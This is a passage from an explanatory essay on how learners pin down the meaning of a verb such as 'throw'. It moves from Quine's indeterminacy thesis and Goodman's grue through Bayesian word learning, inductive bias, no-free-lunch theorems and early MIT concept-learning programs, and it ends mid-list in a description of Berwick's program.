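The same trick works for "throw", most simply for the noun. A *throw stage* is a momentary slice of a throw, and one occurs whenever a throw is in progress. Someone who wanted to translate English "throw" as "throw stage" would have to adjust "same", the numbers and the way English describes duration:

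| What an English speaker says | If "throw" refers to whole throws | If "throw" refers to throw stages |
|---|---|---|
| "That's a throw" | A throw is in progress | A stage of a throw is occurring |
| "This is the same throw as before" (during the swing, then during the flight) | One event was in progress both times | The two stages belong to one event |
| "She made two throws" | Two events happened | Stages occurred that belong to two separate events |
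| "The throw lasted two seconds" | The event lasted two seconds | The stages that belong with this one add up to two seconds |

In every row, the English sentence is true in the same circumstances under both readings, so no answer from an English speaker would distinguish the two readings.

The linguist could rule out "propel" by asking whether "throw" applies to a kicked ball, and "let go of" by asking whether it applies to a dropped one, so neither is a rival of this kind.

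### Which claim affects a learner?

Discussions of gavagai easily run three claims together:

- The examples seen so far fit several concepts.
- All possible observations together would still fit several concepts.
- If they would, there is no fact about which of those concepts a speaker means.

Quine took the shortage of examples for granted. He regarded translating the whole sentence "Gavagai" as "Rabbit" as ordinary induction, which could turn out right or wrong. His indeterminacy thesis consists of the other two claims. *On How to Avoid the Indeterminacy of Translation* (2005) divides the thesis in the same way, and treats the claim that there is no fact of the matter as the more striking half.

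Only the shortage of examples changes how a learner classifies new scenes. If two hypotheses about "throw" disagree about an event that could happen, a speaker's judgment of that event would rule one of them out. So if no possible observation separates two hypotheses, they agree about every event a learner could meet, like the four conjunctions that differed only on impossible scenes. A learner who thinks that "throw" refers to throw stages will call the same events throws as everyone else and count them correctly.

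A learner who thinks that "throw" means "propel", on the other hand, will wrongly call kicking a ball "throwing". There is a fact about what English speakers mean by "throw", and this learner has it wrong.

### Chomsky's objection and Quine's reply

The linguist Noam Chomsky thought that Quine's problem was not peculiar to meaning. A theory of what people mean goes beyond the evidence, so rival theories will fit the same evidence, but this is equally true in physics, where nobody concludes that there are no facts about molecules. In *Quine's Empirical Assumptions*, Chomsky (1969) also rejected the contrast between "genuine" hypotheses about stimulus meaning and merely "analytical" ones about words, because linguists have to infer a speaker's complete set of dispositions to say yes or no from a limited number of answers, just as they infer a grammar.

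This seems right about "throw". No one has asked most English speakers about a robot that flings a teapot into a pond, so a claim about what they would say is already a theory. Yoes reports a related complaint that scientists often postulate theoretical entities, and that Quine gives no good reason why a theory of language should not postulate meanings.

Quine (1970), in *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation*, answers the objection without mentioning Chomsky. He first concedes that readers had relied too heavily on gavagai. The example shows only that the reference of a word can remain open, which he calls the inscrutability of terms. The sentence "Gavagai" still has a good translation. His real-life case is Japanese classifiers, words that accompany numbers in counting. The Japanese phrase for "five oxen" means five oxen whether one reads it as a special form of "five" followed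 by a word for an ox, or as "five head" followed by a word for cattle in general.

His argument about sentences starts from physics:

1. Two physical theories, A and B, can contradict each other and still agree about every possible observation.
2. A linguist can translate a foreign physicist's reports of observations by ordinary induction.
3. The linguist must then translate the physicist's theoretical sentences in a way that fits those reports. Because A and B imply the same observations, either theory will fit.
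4. Suppose the linguist personally accepts A. The linguist is still free to translate the foreigner as believing A or as believing B.

The last step contains Quine's reply to Chomsky. Adopting A settles, from within that theory, what the world is like, but it leaves open what the foreigner believes. Quine therefore calls the indeterminacy of translation "additional" to the underdetermination of physics.

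Newton's mechanics is compatible with two conflicting theories about the center of the universe. One states that it is at absolute rest, and the other that it drifts through space at one meter per second. Any given observer would see a thrown ball move the same way under both theories. A linguist could translate the foreign physicist's word for "at rest" as "drifting at one meter per second" and adjust the other words about motion to match.

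But few people would translate it that way, because it makes the translations longer for no benefit. Quine accepts that simplicity can guide the choice. His argument requires a case in which both translations are about equally simple, though awkward in different places, and he does not give one. In *Word and Object* he explained that a real example would require someone to translate an already translated language again from scratch.

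Quine's 1970 article comes closest to this problem in an example from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. Mathematicians can define numbers as sets in more than one way. John von Neumann defined 5 as the set {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}, which makes the sentence "3 is a member of 5" true. Ernst Zermelo defined 5 as the set {4}, which makes it false. Arithmetic is the same under both definitions. But, as Quine notes, the sentence is nonsense outside such definitions, so an ordinary speaker has no opinion about it for a translator to get wrong.

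Even with a good example, the physical facts may not leave the linguist free to choose, because they might include facts about the speaker's brain that determine which translation is correct. Quine replies that there need not be a separate brain mechanism for every distinction that people can phrase in mental language. This is a sensible warning, but it does not show that any particular distinction lacks one.

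Suppose psychologists found that English speakers remember each throw as a single unit with a beginning and an end. Chomsky could count this as evidence that "throw" refers to whole throws. Quine could answer that someone who used the word to refer to stages would also have to remember which stages belonged together. So Quine seems to have assumed without proof that no further facts could decide whether "throw" refers to whole throws or to stages. Chomsky's objection reveals this assumption but does not show that such facts exist.

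Another gap in the argument is that two theories can predict the same observations without being equally well supported by them, as *Escape from the Humean Predicament* points out. If simplicity is evidence of truth and not just a convenience, then "whole throw" may be a better supported reading of "throw" than its rival. Whether simplicity is evidence of truth is a dispute about evidence in general. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* takes the more moderate view that translation is somewhat indeterminate, but probably not highly so.

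### What adjectives rule out

In 1975, the philosopher Gareth Evans took a more direct approach by asking whether some of Quine's rival readings would still work when speakers combined their words. Williams (2007) sets out and tests Evans's argument in *Gavagai again*.

Suppose that "rabbit" refers to undetached rabbit parts, and that people are looking at a brown rabbit with one white foot. We also have to specify what "white" applies to. If it applies to everything white, the foot is both white and an undetached rabbit part, so people should agree that there is a white rabbit here, and they do not. If "white" applies only to parts of white rabbits, it wrongly excludes white houses. If it applies to any part of any white thing, the toes count as white because they are parts of a white foot, so people should again agree that there is a white rabbit.

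Throws have parts in time, which cause the same difficulty. A pitcher may wind up slowly and then hurl the ball very fast. The windup is part of the throw, so if "throw" referred to parts of throws, people should be willing to call the windup a slow throw.

Jerry Fodor added a simpler case in 1993. If "rabbit" means "undetached part of a rabbit" and "ear" means "undetached part of an ear", then an ear is both a rabbit and an ear, because it is part of a rabbit and, trivially, part of itself. By the same reasoning, a windup would be both a windup and a throw.

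Williams partly repairs the parts reading by proposing that "white" applies to a rabbit part when all the parts that belong with it make up something white on the outside. The conversation determines which parts belong together. In talk about rabbits, a white foot belongs with the rest of the brown rabbit, so it does not count as white. This answers Evans, but Fodor's case is harder because the word "ear" can change the topic halfway through a sentence. Someone tugging a rabbit's ear could then truthfully say that it is a white ear and also a mostly black rabbit, which an English speaker would take as a joke.

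Williams finds that the rabbit-stage reading can handle counting and the past tense, although verbs require one change. Nothing John did at a single instant makes "John read *War and Peace* yesterday" true, so the theory has to use whole intervals. The verb "throw" would presumably need the same treatment, since Siskind defines a throw as taking up two intervals with a release between them. With this change, Williams judges the case for stages strong and the case for parts weak. So an argument like Evans's can eliminate some of Quine's rival interpretations without reducing them to one.

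Evans also suggested that a word refers to things whose boundaries its speakers are sensitive to. This favors whole throws, because people care when throws begin and end. A basketball referee, for example, may have to decide whether the ball left a player's hand before the buzzer. But the linguist assumes this rule rather than learning it from people's yes and no answers. Quine had noticed that linguists have a similar expectation, that a short word will name a conspicuous whole object and not a part of one. He accepted this as a working assumption, as long as they did not mistake it for a law about how people speak. Psychologists have since tested whether children have comparable expectations.

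### A word for throws until 2030

Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction is closer to the learner's problem than gavagai is. Goodman coined the word "grue" for any object that is either green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two generalizations imply different colors for an emerald first examined after that date.

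The same can be done to "throw". Call an event a *thrick* if it happens before 2030 and is a throw, or happens later and is a kick. Every throw that a learner has ever seen is a thrick. Negative examples do not help, because a kick in 2026 is neither a throw nor a thrick. A learner who took "throw" to mean *thrick* would use the word correctly until 2030 and then start calling kicks throws. Unlike the difference between throws and throw stages, this difference affects which events the learner calls throws, so examples will eventually reveal it.

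The date in the definition of "thrick" is not a good reason to dismiss it, because "throw" would also need a date in its definition if the learner started from different concepts. Suppose that a *krow* is a kick before 2030 and a throw afterwards. A learner who started with "thrick" and "krow" as basic concepts would have to define "throw" as "a thrick before 2030 and a krow afterwards". Burke makes the general point that calling "grue" strange does not remove the logical problem. Leaving dates out of the learner's features would stop only this version of the problem. If all the examples came from one park, they would also fit "a throw in this park or a kick anywhere else".

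In *Natural Kinds*, Quine (1969) connects grue with a puzzle about ravens from the philosopher Carl Hempel. A black raven is evidence that all ravens are black. That claim is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a green leaf, which is neither black nor a raven, should also be evidence for it. Hardly anyone thinks it is. Quine suggests that ravens and black things form kinds, but non-ravens and non-black things do not. Things that are not throws do not form a kind either, since they include sneezes, sunsets and the boiling of kettles. A learner who hears that a sneeze is not a throw therefore learns almost nothing about the boundary of the concept.

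Quine traces the difference to an "innate flair that we have for natural kinds". Before people learn any words, some things already seem more alike to them than others. Two throws look alike whatever their dates, but a throw in 2029 does not look much like a kick in 2031. A learner with this sense of similarity generalizes from throws to further throws and never considers "thrick".

Quine held that people are born with a preference that helps them learn words, even though he is known for the worry that nothing fixes a word's meaning. This preference is an inductive bias of the kind that Mitchell showed a learner must have.

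Quine attributes the success of this sense of similarity to natural selection, and adds that people revise it as they mature and as science advances (passage reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes*, 2012). Selection can explain why this sense has worked so far, but it cannot guarantee that it will keep working, because our ancestors' successes all happened before 2030 and are equally consistent with a sense of similarity that fails afterwards.

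The computer scientist John McCarthy, in *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), thought that artificial intelligence should avoid the raven problem rather than solve it. A baby cannot formulate "all non-black things are non-ravens", so it never has to decide whether a leaf supports that hypothesis. McCarthy proposed giving a robot a similarly limited language for its hypotheses. He also suspected that learners start with more than Quine assumed. He argued that babies may already divide the world into separate objects, which would help explain why they find "apple" easier than "yellow".

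Chomsky likewise thought that learners start with more than Quine allowed. He noted that even on Quine's account, they begin with a sense of similarity, some logic, simple forms of induction and an ability to form associations. He also warned that when an experimenter assembles a concept from simple physical properties, an animal may fail to learn it because it does not match the concepts the animal naturally uses, and not because the animal is bad at learning. Both men thought that people need an innate bias to learn, but they differed over how strong it is and what it contains.

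An innate sense of similarity can keep a learner from adopting "thrick", but it does not determine whether a kick is similar enough to a throw to share its name. Learners still need examples to work that out, as they do for the Dutch and English verbs for cutting.

### Are some meanings more natural than others?

Unlike Quine, who attributed the preference for green over grue to the learner, David Lewis argued in the 1980s that it has its basis in the world. He held that some properties are more *natural* than others, meaning roughly that things sharing them really resemble one another. In his view, if two interpretations of a language fit its speakers' usage equally well, the correct one is the one that gives their words the more natural meanings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* discusses this idea under the name "reference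 magnetism".

Lewis was answering an argument by Hilary Putnam that was much broader than Quine's gavagai example. Suppose every object has some other object as its stand-in. An interpreter can take each name to refer to the stand-in of its usual bearer, and each predicate to apply to the stand-ins of the things it usually applies to. Every sentence keeps its truth value, so usage alone does not establish that "the ball" refers to the ball. Lewis held that such an interpretation is wrong because its predicates apply to arbitrary collections. If he is right, there can be a fact about what a word means even when all possible answers from speakers leave the question open, and Quine was wrong to deny that there is one.

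It is less clear that naturalness decides between whole throws and throw stages. Williams lists naturalness, simplicity and causal connection among the constraints an opponent of Quine might appeal to, and observes that the opponent still has to show that naturalness excludes the rival reading. Causal connection looks unpromising, since rabbit stages are found exactly where rabbits are. Naturalness would have to favor a whole throw over its momentary slices, but the slices of a throw seem to resemble one another about as much as throws do.

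Lewis's proposal also does not imply that a learner will find the natural meaning. It concerns what makes an interpretation correct, and a child disposed to guess "thrick" would still guess it. Natural meanings help only a learner whose own sense of similarity happens to favor them.

Even a learner who favors natural properties may not arrive at the meaning of "throw". Lewis measured a property's naturalness by how briefly it can be defined in terms of the most basic properties, such as those in physics. "Propel" involves only a force and a movement, while "throw" also involves a hand or something like it, a release, and a flight without support, so "propel" is more natural by this measure. But English speakers mean something narrower by "throw", since they don't call a kick a throw, and a learner can discover this only from how they use the word.

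## What can a learner assume in order to generalise?

Examples alone don't determine which of the concepts that fit them is right, so a learner needs a *bias*, which Mitchell defined in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from agreement with the examples. A bias is good or bad depending on whether it leads the learner to the right concept, and the word doesn't imply prejudice here.

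*Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and Desjardins, 1995) distinguishes *representational* biases, which determine what hypotheses a learner can form, from *procedural* biases, which determine the order in which it considers them. The restriction to conjunctions and the choice of five features are representational biases. Starting with the most specific hypothesis, as Find-S does, is a procedural bias.

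In their terms, a representational bias is *strong* if it leaves few hypotheses and *correct* if the target concept is one of them. Restricting the learner to the 243 conjunctions is a strong bias, and a correct one until "throw" has to cover punches as well. A learner that merely preferred conjunctions could consider other hypotheses once it saw a punch given as an example of "throw". But there would be billions of them, so it would also need some way to rank them.

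### Where a bias can come from

Mitchell (1980) suggests several sources of bias, the most obvious being knowledge of the subject. Gordon and Desjardins imagine a program that learns which blocks stay put on a table after seeing a small blue cube stay and a small red sphere roll off. If the program goes by color, it will predict that a small blue sphere stays, but if it goes by shape, it will correctly predict that the sphere rolls off. Similarly, someone who knows a little about how things move will ignore a ball's color and look at what set it flying. Such knowledge can also be wrong. A learner convinced that only people throw things would think a bystander was mistaken to say "throw" of a pitching machine.

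The learner's intended use for the concept may also guide how it generalises. A spectator behind home plate who needs to know when to duck is safer with a broad concept that includes batted balls, since they hurt as much as thrown ones. An official scorer who has to charge a fielder with a bad throw needs a narrow concept. Mitchell pointed out that including too much and including too little are different errors, and one can do more harm than the other. But English usage doesn't depend on a particular learner's needs, and the spectator could duck at all the right moments while wrongly believing that "throw" means "propel".

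Learners can use concepts they already know to predict what a new one will be like. *Induction in Language Learning* (Perfors, 2014) describes how English-speaking two-year-olds extend a new noun to things of the same shape. This matches their vocabulary, since English count nouns tend to group things by shape. A learner who knows that "push" and "drop" apply to almost any object could likewise expect "throw" to apply to shoes after seeing only balls thrown. The analogy fails when a new verb doesn't follow the pattern of the known ones. English speakers who have learned that "cut" applies whatever the tool will make mistakes in Dutch, which has different verbs for cutting with a knife and cutting with scissors.

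Known words can even help a learner rule out "propel" as the meaning of "throw". Suppose a child knows "kick" and assumes that nothing has two names, an assumption psychologists call *mutual exclusivity*. If "throw" meant "propel", it would cover kicks, which already have a name, so the child rejects that meaning without being told that a kick isn't a throw. But the assumption is often false. Perfors notes that a cat is also a pet and an animal, and many throws are also tosses. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, suggest that a learner could treat an overlapping meaning as less likely instead of impossible. They also discuss the linguist Eve Clark's weaker principle that no two words have exactly the same meaning. This principle lets "throw" overlap with "toss", but it doesn't exclude "propel".

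Mitchell also included a preference for simple and general hypotheses. A learner who sees only throws and relies on this preference alone would conclude that everything is a throw, because the simplest list of requirements is the empty one, which every event meets. Negative examples would prevent this, and so can another item on Mitchell's list, knowledge of how the speaker chose the examples.

### The size principle

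A learner might assume that the speaker picks examples at random from everything the word covers. If "throw" meant "propel", some of the examples would then probably be kicks or pushes. Their absence is evidence against that meaning, even though nobody has said whether a kick is a throw.

The psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum built a theory of concept learning on this idea in 1999, and Tenenbaum and Xu (2000), in *Word learning as Bayesian inference*, applied it to words. Each hypothesis *h* has a *prior* probability p(h), which is how plausible the learner finds it before any examples. It also has a *likelihood* p(X | h), the probability of getting the examples X if *h* is right. Bayes' rule combines them:

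p(h | X) = p(X | h) p(h) / Σ p(X | h′) p(h′)

The sum runs over all the hypotheses, so that their new probabilities add up to 1. If *h* covers size(h) kinds of instance and the speaker picks *n* examples at random, then

p(X | h) = (1 / size(h))^n if *h* covers every example, and 0 if it doesn't.

According to the *size principle*, smaller concepts give a higher probability to the examples they cover, and their advantage over larger ones grows exponentially with the number of examples.

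Suppose "throw" covers 20 kinds of scene and "propel" covers 60, including those 20. A speaker illustrating "throw" has a 1 in 20 chance of choosing a given kind of throw, while a speaker illustrating "propel" has a 1 in 60 chance. One throw therefore favors "throw" by 3 to 1, and three throws favor it by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1.

The same reasoning can lead the learner to too narrow a meaning. Suppose all three examples were overhand throws of a ball, which make up five of the 20 kinds. The examples then favour "overhand throw of a ball" over "throw" by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1. The narrower meaning stays ahead until the speaker uses the word for an underarm throw, which reduces that meaning's likelihood to zero.

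For a learner who starts with only these three hypotheses and finds them equally plausible, the probabilities change as follows.

| Examples so far | "Overhand throw of a ball" | "Throw" | "Propel" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| One overhand throw of a ball | 75% | 19% | 6% |
| Three overhand throws of a ball | 98.4% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| The same three and an underarm throw | 0% | 98.8% | 1.2% |

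To decide whether the word applies to a new event, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that cover it. After one overhand throw, the learner gives an underarm throw a 25% chance of being a "throw" and a kick a 6% chance. After three overhand throws, the chances fall to 1.6% and less than 0.1%, so the learner has become confident, wrongly, that "throw" excludes underarm throws.

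With a better prior, the learner would still have favoured "throw" after three examples. If it had started out thinking "throw" 100 times as plausible as "overhand throw of a ball", perhaps because few verbs are so specific, "throw" would have led by 100 to 64. A fourth overhand throw would have put the narrower meaning ahead by 256 to 100. A learner following the subset principle would have picked the narrowest hypothesis after a single throw, however implausible it was at the start.

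Xu and Tenenbaum stress that the size principle can't replace a prior. If every possible set of instances starts out equally likely, the set containing only the examples seen so far always ends up the most probable, which is the lookup table again. To generalise, a learner must give nearly all sets a prior probability at or close to zero.

They tested the theory with nouns. In one experiment, 22 adults saw a picture of an animal, vegetable or vehicle with a made-up name (a Dalmatian called a "fep", for example) and picked out the other feps from 24 pictures. After one example, people chose other members of the same everyday category, such as other dogs, 76% of the time. After three examples from the same narrow group, such as three Dalmatians, they did so only 16% of the time. After three more varied examples, such as three different kinds of dog, they did so 91% of the time.

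Another experiment, with 36 three- and four-year-olds, tested whether children were responding only to how often they heard the word. Some saw one toy that the experimenter named three times, and others saw three similar toys, each named once. The first group accepted other members of the everyday category 40% of the time, and the second group 6%. Both groups heard the word three times, always with a toy that had the features of both the narrow category and the everyday one. A learner that only tracked which features accompany the word would have no reason to treat the two cases differently.

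These results are good evidence that people notice suspicious coincidences among examples. But animals and vegetables fall into a neat tree of categories, which the researchers reconstructed from adults' similarity ratings. Events don't divide as neatly, and the sizes in the formula depend on how the learner divides them. If a soccer fan distinguished another 80 kinds of kick, "propel" would cover 140 kinds of scene, and three throws would favor "throw" by 343 to 1 instead of 27 to 1, even though the fan had seen the same events.

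### When the examples aren't a random sample

The figure of 64 to 1 also holds only if every kind of throw is equally likely. At a ballpark, perhaps four throws in five are overhand throws of a ball. A speaker there who meant "throw" would produce three of those in a row about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512), so "overhand throw of a ball" should be favoured by only about 2 to 1. A learner who overlooks this will wrongly conclude that the verb means only overhand throws of a ball, because baseball players usually throw that way.

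Sometimes the choice of examples doesn't depend on what the word means. If a child throws a ball overhand three times, asking "throw?" each time, and a parent says yes each time, the examples are all overhand because the child chose to throw that way. They would have been the same whether the word meant "throw", "propel" or "overhand throw of a ball". The likelihood is then 1 for every hypothesis that fits the answers and 0 for the rest, so the hypotheses that fit keep the same relative probabilities they had before the examples.

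Xu and Tenenbaum compared learning from examples chosen by a teacher with learning from examples chosen by the learner. In one condition, the experimenter pointed to three very similar objects and named each of them. In the other, she named one object and offered the child a sticker for finding two more of the same kind. Children chose cautiously and picked similar objects, so they ended up with much the same three examples. Both children and adults kept to a narrow meaning when the experimenter had chosen the examples, and generalised more broadly when they had chosen for themselves. The number of examples cannot explain this difference, because it was the same in both conditions.

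A good teacher chooses examples deliberately. To teach "throw", she might show a woman throwing a ball overhand, a boy tossing a shoe underarm and a pitching machine, because together they quickly rule out the narrow hypotheses. A learner who knows that the examples were chosen to teach the word can conclude that the differences among them don't matter. That conclusion would be risky if the learner had overheard a bystander commenting on whatever happened in the park.

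The formula also assumes that every example is correct. If the bystander speaks too early and the learner attaches "throw" to picking up the ball, the correct hypothesis gets a likelihood of zero, and no later example can raise its probability again. Allowing each example a small chance of being an error fixes this, because one bad example then lowers a hypothesis's probability without eliminating it.

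### Simple in which language?

A preference for simplicity depends on how the learner writes its hypotheses down, although it seems less arbitrary than a list of 243 permitted concepts. Suppose a learner's basic terms are "propelled", "by hand" and "flies unsupported". "Propel" takes one term and "throw" takes three, so "propel" is simpler. Another learner has the basic terms "throw", "kick", "hit" and "roll". For this learner "throw" takes one term, and "propel" becomes "throw or kick or hit or roll". If both learners see the same three throws and choose the simplest hypothesis containing at least one term, they will choose different concepts.

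The standard mathematical measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) defines the complexity K(x) of data *x* as the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs *x*. Changing the language changes K(x) by at most a constant, because any program in the old language can run in the new one with an interpreter added, and the interpreter has the same length whatever *x* is.

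The constant hardly matters when there is a lot of data, but it can matter more than the examples when a learner has heard a verb only a few times. In *Solomonoff induction*, which formalizes the preference for short programs, each additional bit of length halves a hypothesis's prior. If a language makes "throw" ten bits longer than "propel", the prior odds are 1,024 to 1 against "throw". Each random example of a throw shifts the odds toward "throw" by a factor of three, so "throw" becomes the more probable hypothesis only with the seventh example. If the difference were 100 bits, it would take 64 examples.

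One popular argument for Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits, seems to avoid this problem. There are few short hypotheses, so it would be a coincidence if a bad one fitted all the examples. Suppose a learner has 243 hypotheses, and someone picks 39 scenes at random and labels them correctly. A hypothesis that is wrong about at least a fifth of such scenes has at most a 0.8^39 chance of fitting all 39, so the chance that any of the 243 is this wrong and still fits is at most about 4%. The same limit applies to *any* 243 hypotheses that the learner fixed in advance, including absurd ones.

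Buntine (1990), in *Myths and Legends in Learning Classification Rules*, accepts the mathematics but doubts that it explains why the razor works. Nothing guarantees that any of the short hypotheses will fit. A learner with a badly chosen measure of simplicity searches where it is easy to search, and the right hypothesis may be elsewhere. If its 243 hypotheses are absurd, probably none will survive and it will have learned nothing. Buntine suggests that the razor works in practice because people are good at picking suitable features and notation before the program starts. The five features used for "throw" were certainly picked this way, by people who had already thought hard about the verb.

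*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) makes a similar point about neural networks. It argues that the choice of language is part of the inductive bias, so a network's preference for simple solutions is a substantive assumption that needs its own justification. *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026) proposes avoiding the choice of language by measuring how easily machine learning systems learn a meaning instead of how briefly someone can describe it. By this measure, meanings that many languages share tend to be easy to learn. The paper concedes that different meanings might be easy for a different kind of network to learn, but conjectures that such differences even out. If so, researchers could use the world's languages to work out what human learners find natural.

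### What the no-free-lunch theorems establish

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which go further than Mitchell's argument by comparing learners with any biases. The theorems show that, over all possible yes/no problems, every learner averages 50% accuracy on instances it hasn't seen.

The result depends on three conditions. The average must give equal weight to every possible labeling of the instances, and it must include only instances that were not among the examples. The method of scoring answers must also be suitable, as counting errors is. Wolpert notes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that the theorems hold only for measures of loss that meet certain conditions.

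The five labeled scenes leave 27 kinds of instance unlabeled. If the word means "throw", the conjunction learner is right about every possible event, and a learner that reverses its answers gets all 27 wrong. But across all 134,217,728 concepts that fit the five labels, both learners average 13.5 right out of 27. The conjunction learner's success with "throw" is offset by its failures on arbitrary concepts that no language has a word for.

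Wolpert applies the theorem to two scientists choosing among several learning methods. Scientist A uses *cross-validation*, training each method on part of the data and keeping the one that does best on the rest. Scientist B keeps the one that does worst. Under the theorem's conditions, there is no reason to expect A's choice to do better than B's on unseen instances.

In a 2014 textbook, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David proved a version that doesn't average over problems. For every learner that sees fewer than half of the possible instances, there is some problem on which it is likely to do badly but another learner would do perfectly. This version counts accuracy on all instances, including those the learner has seen.

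Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald, in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022), explain why the theorems don't make all learning methods equally unjustified. The theorems treat a learner as a fixed rule that turns data into predictions. But many standard methods need a set of hypotheses as well as data, and they provably do about as well as that set allows. So a method can be justified relative to the assumption that "throw" is one of the 243 conjunctions. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) adds that no set of hypotheses has an absolute justification, because each one does badly in some situations.

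### Is the world simpler than the theorems assume?

Goldblum and colleagues accept the no-free-lunch theorems but think they should not influence how we build learners. They object that the theorems give equal weight to every possible labeling, when almost all labelings are random noise that no program can compress much. At most one in 512 bit strings of a given length can be compressed by ten bits or more. If real labels can be compressed a great deal, the theorems average over the wrong problems.

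The researchers tested this by using trained neural networks to compress the labels in real datasets. Even counting the space needed to store the network, the compressed labels were usually much shorter than a plain list. They then rearranged tables of data, such as records of airline delays, into small images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks predicted well even though neighboring pixels in these images had no meaningful relation, and a calculation based on how compressible the networks were accounted for most of their accuracy.

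Language models also favor simple patterns. The team generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15. Versions of GPT-3 assigned a sequence exponentially lower probability as the shortest formula for it grew longer. Even untrained GPT-2 models, with random weights, produced simpler strings of zeros and ones than chance would, so some of the preference comes from the design of the network.

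Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a learner should keep a very large hypothesis space and merely prefer the simple hypotheses. Their mathematical support is a limit on how much worse a hypothesis *h* can do on new cases than on *n* randomly chosen examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new cases ≤ error on the examples + √[(K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Here K(h) is the length of *h* in bits, in a code where no complete description is the beginning of another. The formula doesn't depend on the number of hypotheses, so there can be infinitely many. If a 100-bit hypothesis fits 10,000 labeled scenes, then with 95% confidence it is wrong about at most 6% of new scenes from the same source. With ten scenes, the limit is above 100%, so it rules nothing out. The formula can therefore justify preferring simpler hypotheses in a program trained on thousands of videos, but not in a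 child who has seen ten throws.

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Andrew Gordon Wilson, who also worked on the 2023 paper, calls such preferences "soft inductive biases" and argues that there is no need to restrict the hypothesis space. Goldblum and colleagues showed the advantage in an experiment with two vision networks. The small one did better than the large one on small datasets and worse on a big one, but a combination of the two, with a penalty for relying on the large one, did well on both. A soft bias would also help a learner who hears "throw" used for a punch. The learner could give "propelled, and either flies unsupported or never leaves the body" a low prior and turn to it when no single conjunction fits.

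Goldblum and colleagues take a more favourable view of cross-validation. They calculate that someone who used 20,000 held-back examples to choose among 100 million models could be 99% sure that the winner's accuracy on new data would be within 3.4 percentage points of its measured accuracy. This doesn't contradict Wolpert, because the calculation guarantees only that the measurement is roughly right. Some models score well because of what the data are like, and if the labels were random, the measurement would correctly show that every model was guessing.

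However, people collected and labeled these datasets, and people label what they find natural, so the datasets are not a neutral sample of the world. Somebody might compile a thousand videos of throwing, but nobody would compile a thousand videos of throws before 2030 and kicks afterwards. The compressible labels therefore reflect human concepts as well as the structure of events. This hardly matters for a program that has to learn human words, since those are the concepts it needs, but it matters more for the claim that simplicity is a guide to nature in general.

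Work from 2026 has not settled the argument. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) agrees that a learner cannot generalise if it starts with equal belief in every possible function. It objects that both main schools of statistics leave the choice of starting assumptions to human judgment, Bayesians when they pick a prior and frequentists when they decide which hypotheses to test. Instead, it proposes universal induction, Solomonoff's general preference for short programs. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* considers treating simplicity as a basic principle of reasoning, or supposing that the world tends to generate simple data, but holds that the networks' preference for simplicity still needs a justification.

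A general preference for simplicity lets a learner rule out billions of arbitrary sets, but it doesn't favour "throw" over "propel". Both concepts are simple, and when every example is a throw, "propel" fits with fewer requirements. To prefer "throw", the learner also needs a kick labelled as not a throw, an assumption about how the speaker chose the examples, or a vocabulary in which throwing is already a basic term.

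## How did early programs learn or recognise verbs, and what were they given?

Around 1970 Patrick Winston, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from scenes of toy blocks. He described it in *Learning Structural Descriptions from Examples*, published in 1975. Others at MIT soon adapted its method to verbs.

Winston's program described a scene as a network of parts and relations. In an arch, two blocks stand upright, a third lies across them, and the uprights support it. The program formed a starting description from the first arch and revised it as the teacher showed it more scenes.

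Some of the most useful scenes were not arches. If the teacher pushed the uprights together until they touched and said that this was not an arch, the network for the new scene differed from the program's description in one relation. That relation had to be the reason, so the program recorded that the uprights must not touch. Winston called such a scene a *near miss*, a negative example that differs from a positive one in a single relevant respect. Further arches made the description more general. After seeing an arch with a wedge on top, for example, the program no longer required the top piece to be a brick.

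For the five-feature learner of "throw", a negative example rules out more conjunctions the closer it is to a throw. After one ordinary throw, 32 conjunctions fit. A bowled ball labelled "not a throw" lacks only unsupported flight, so it removes every conjunction that doesn't require flight and leaves 16. A pushed box, used instead, leaves 24 because it lacks both separation and flight, and either could be the reason it isn't a throw. A sneeze, in which a person acts but none of the other features is present, leaves 30.

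Winston's program therefore depended on a teacher who knew what an arch was and which relations the program could represent. People who learn "throw" by watching a game of catch rarely have such a teacher.

### Murder and assassination

In *Learning Word Meanings from Examples*, Berwick extended Winston's approach to verbs such as "murder" and "donate". He published a first version in 1983. His guiding idea was that two verbs are close in meaning if they play similar causal roles in similar stories.

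The program read short plot summaries in simple English. In the summary of *Macbeth*, Macbeth assassinates Duncan because he wants to be king, and Macduff kills Macbeth because of the assassination. In *Hamlet*, Claudius murders the old king because he wants the crown, and Hamlet kills Claudius because of the murder. A program that can recognise "murder" but has not encountered "assassinate" should be able to connect the two verbs.

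It worked in four steps:

1. It parsed the sentence. An English sentence normally has a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase, and a verb phrase needs a verb, so the unknown word in "Macbeth assassinates Duncan" must be one. The subject is normally the one who acts, and the object is the one affected.
2. It built a network in which people and things were points, verbs were links between them, and further links recorded what caused what.
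3. It compared the links around the unknown verb with those around each verb in another story, pairing those who act only with others who act. In the comparison of *Hamlet* with *Macbeth*, this filter removed 41 of 66 relations.
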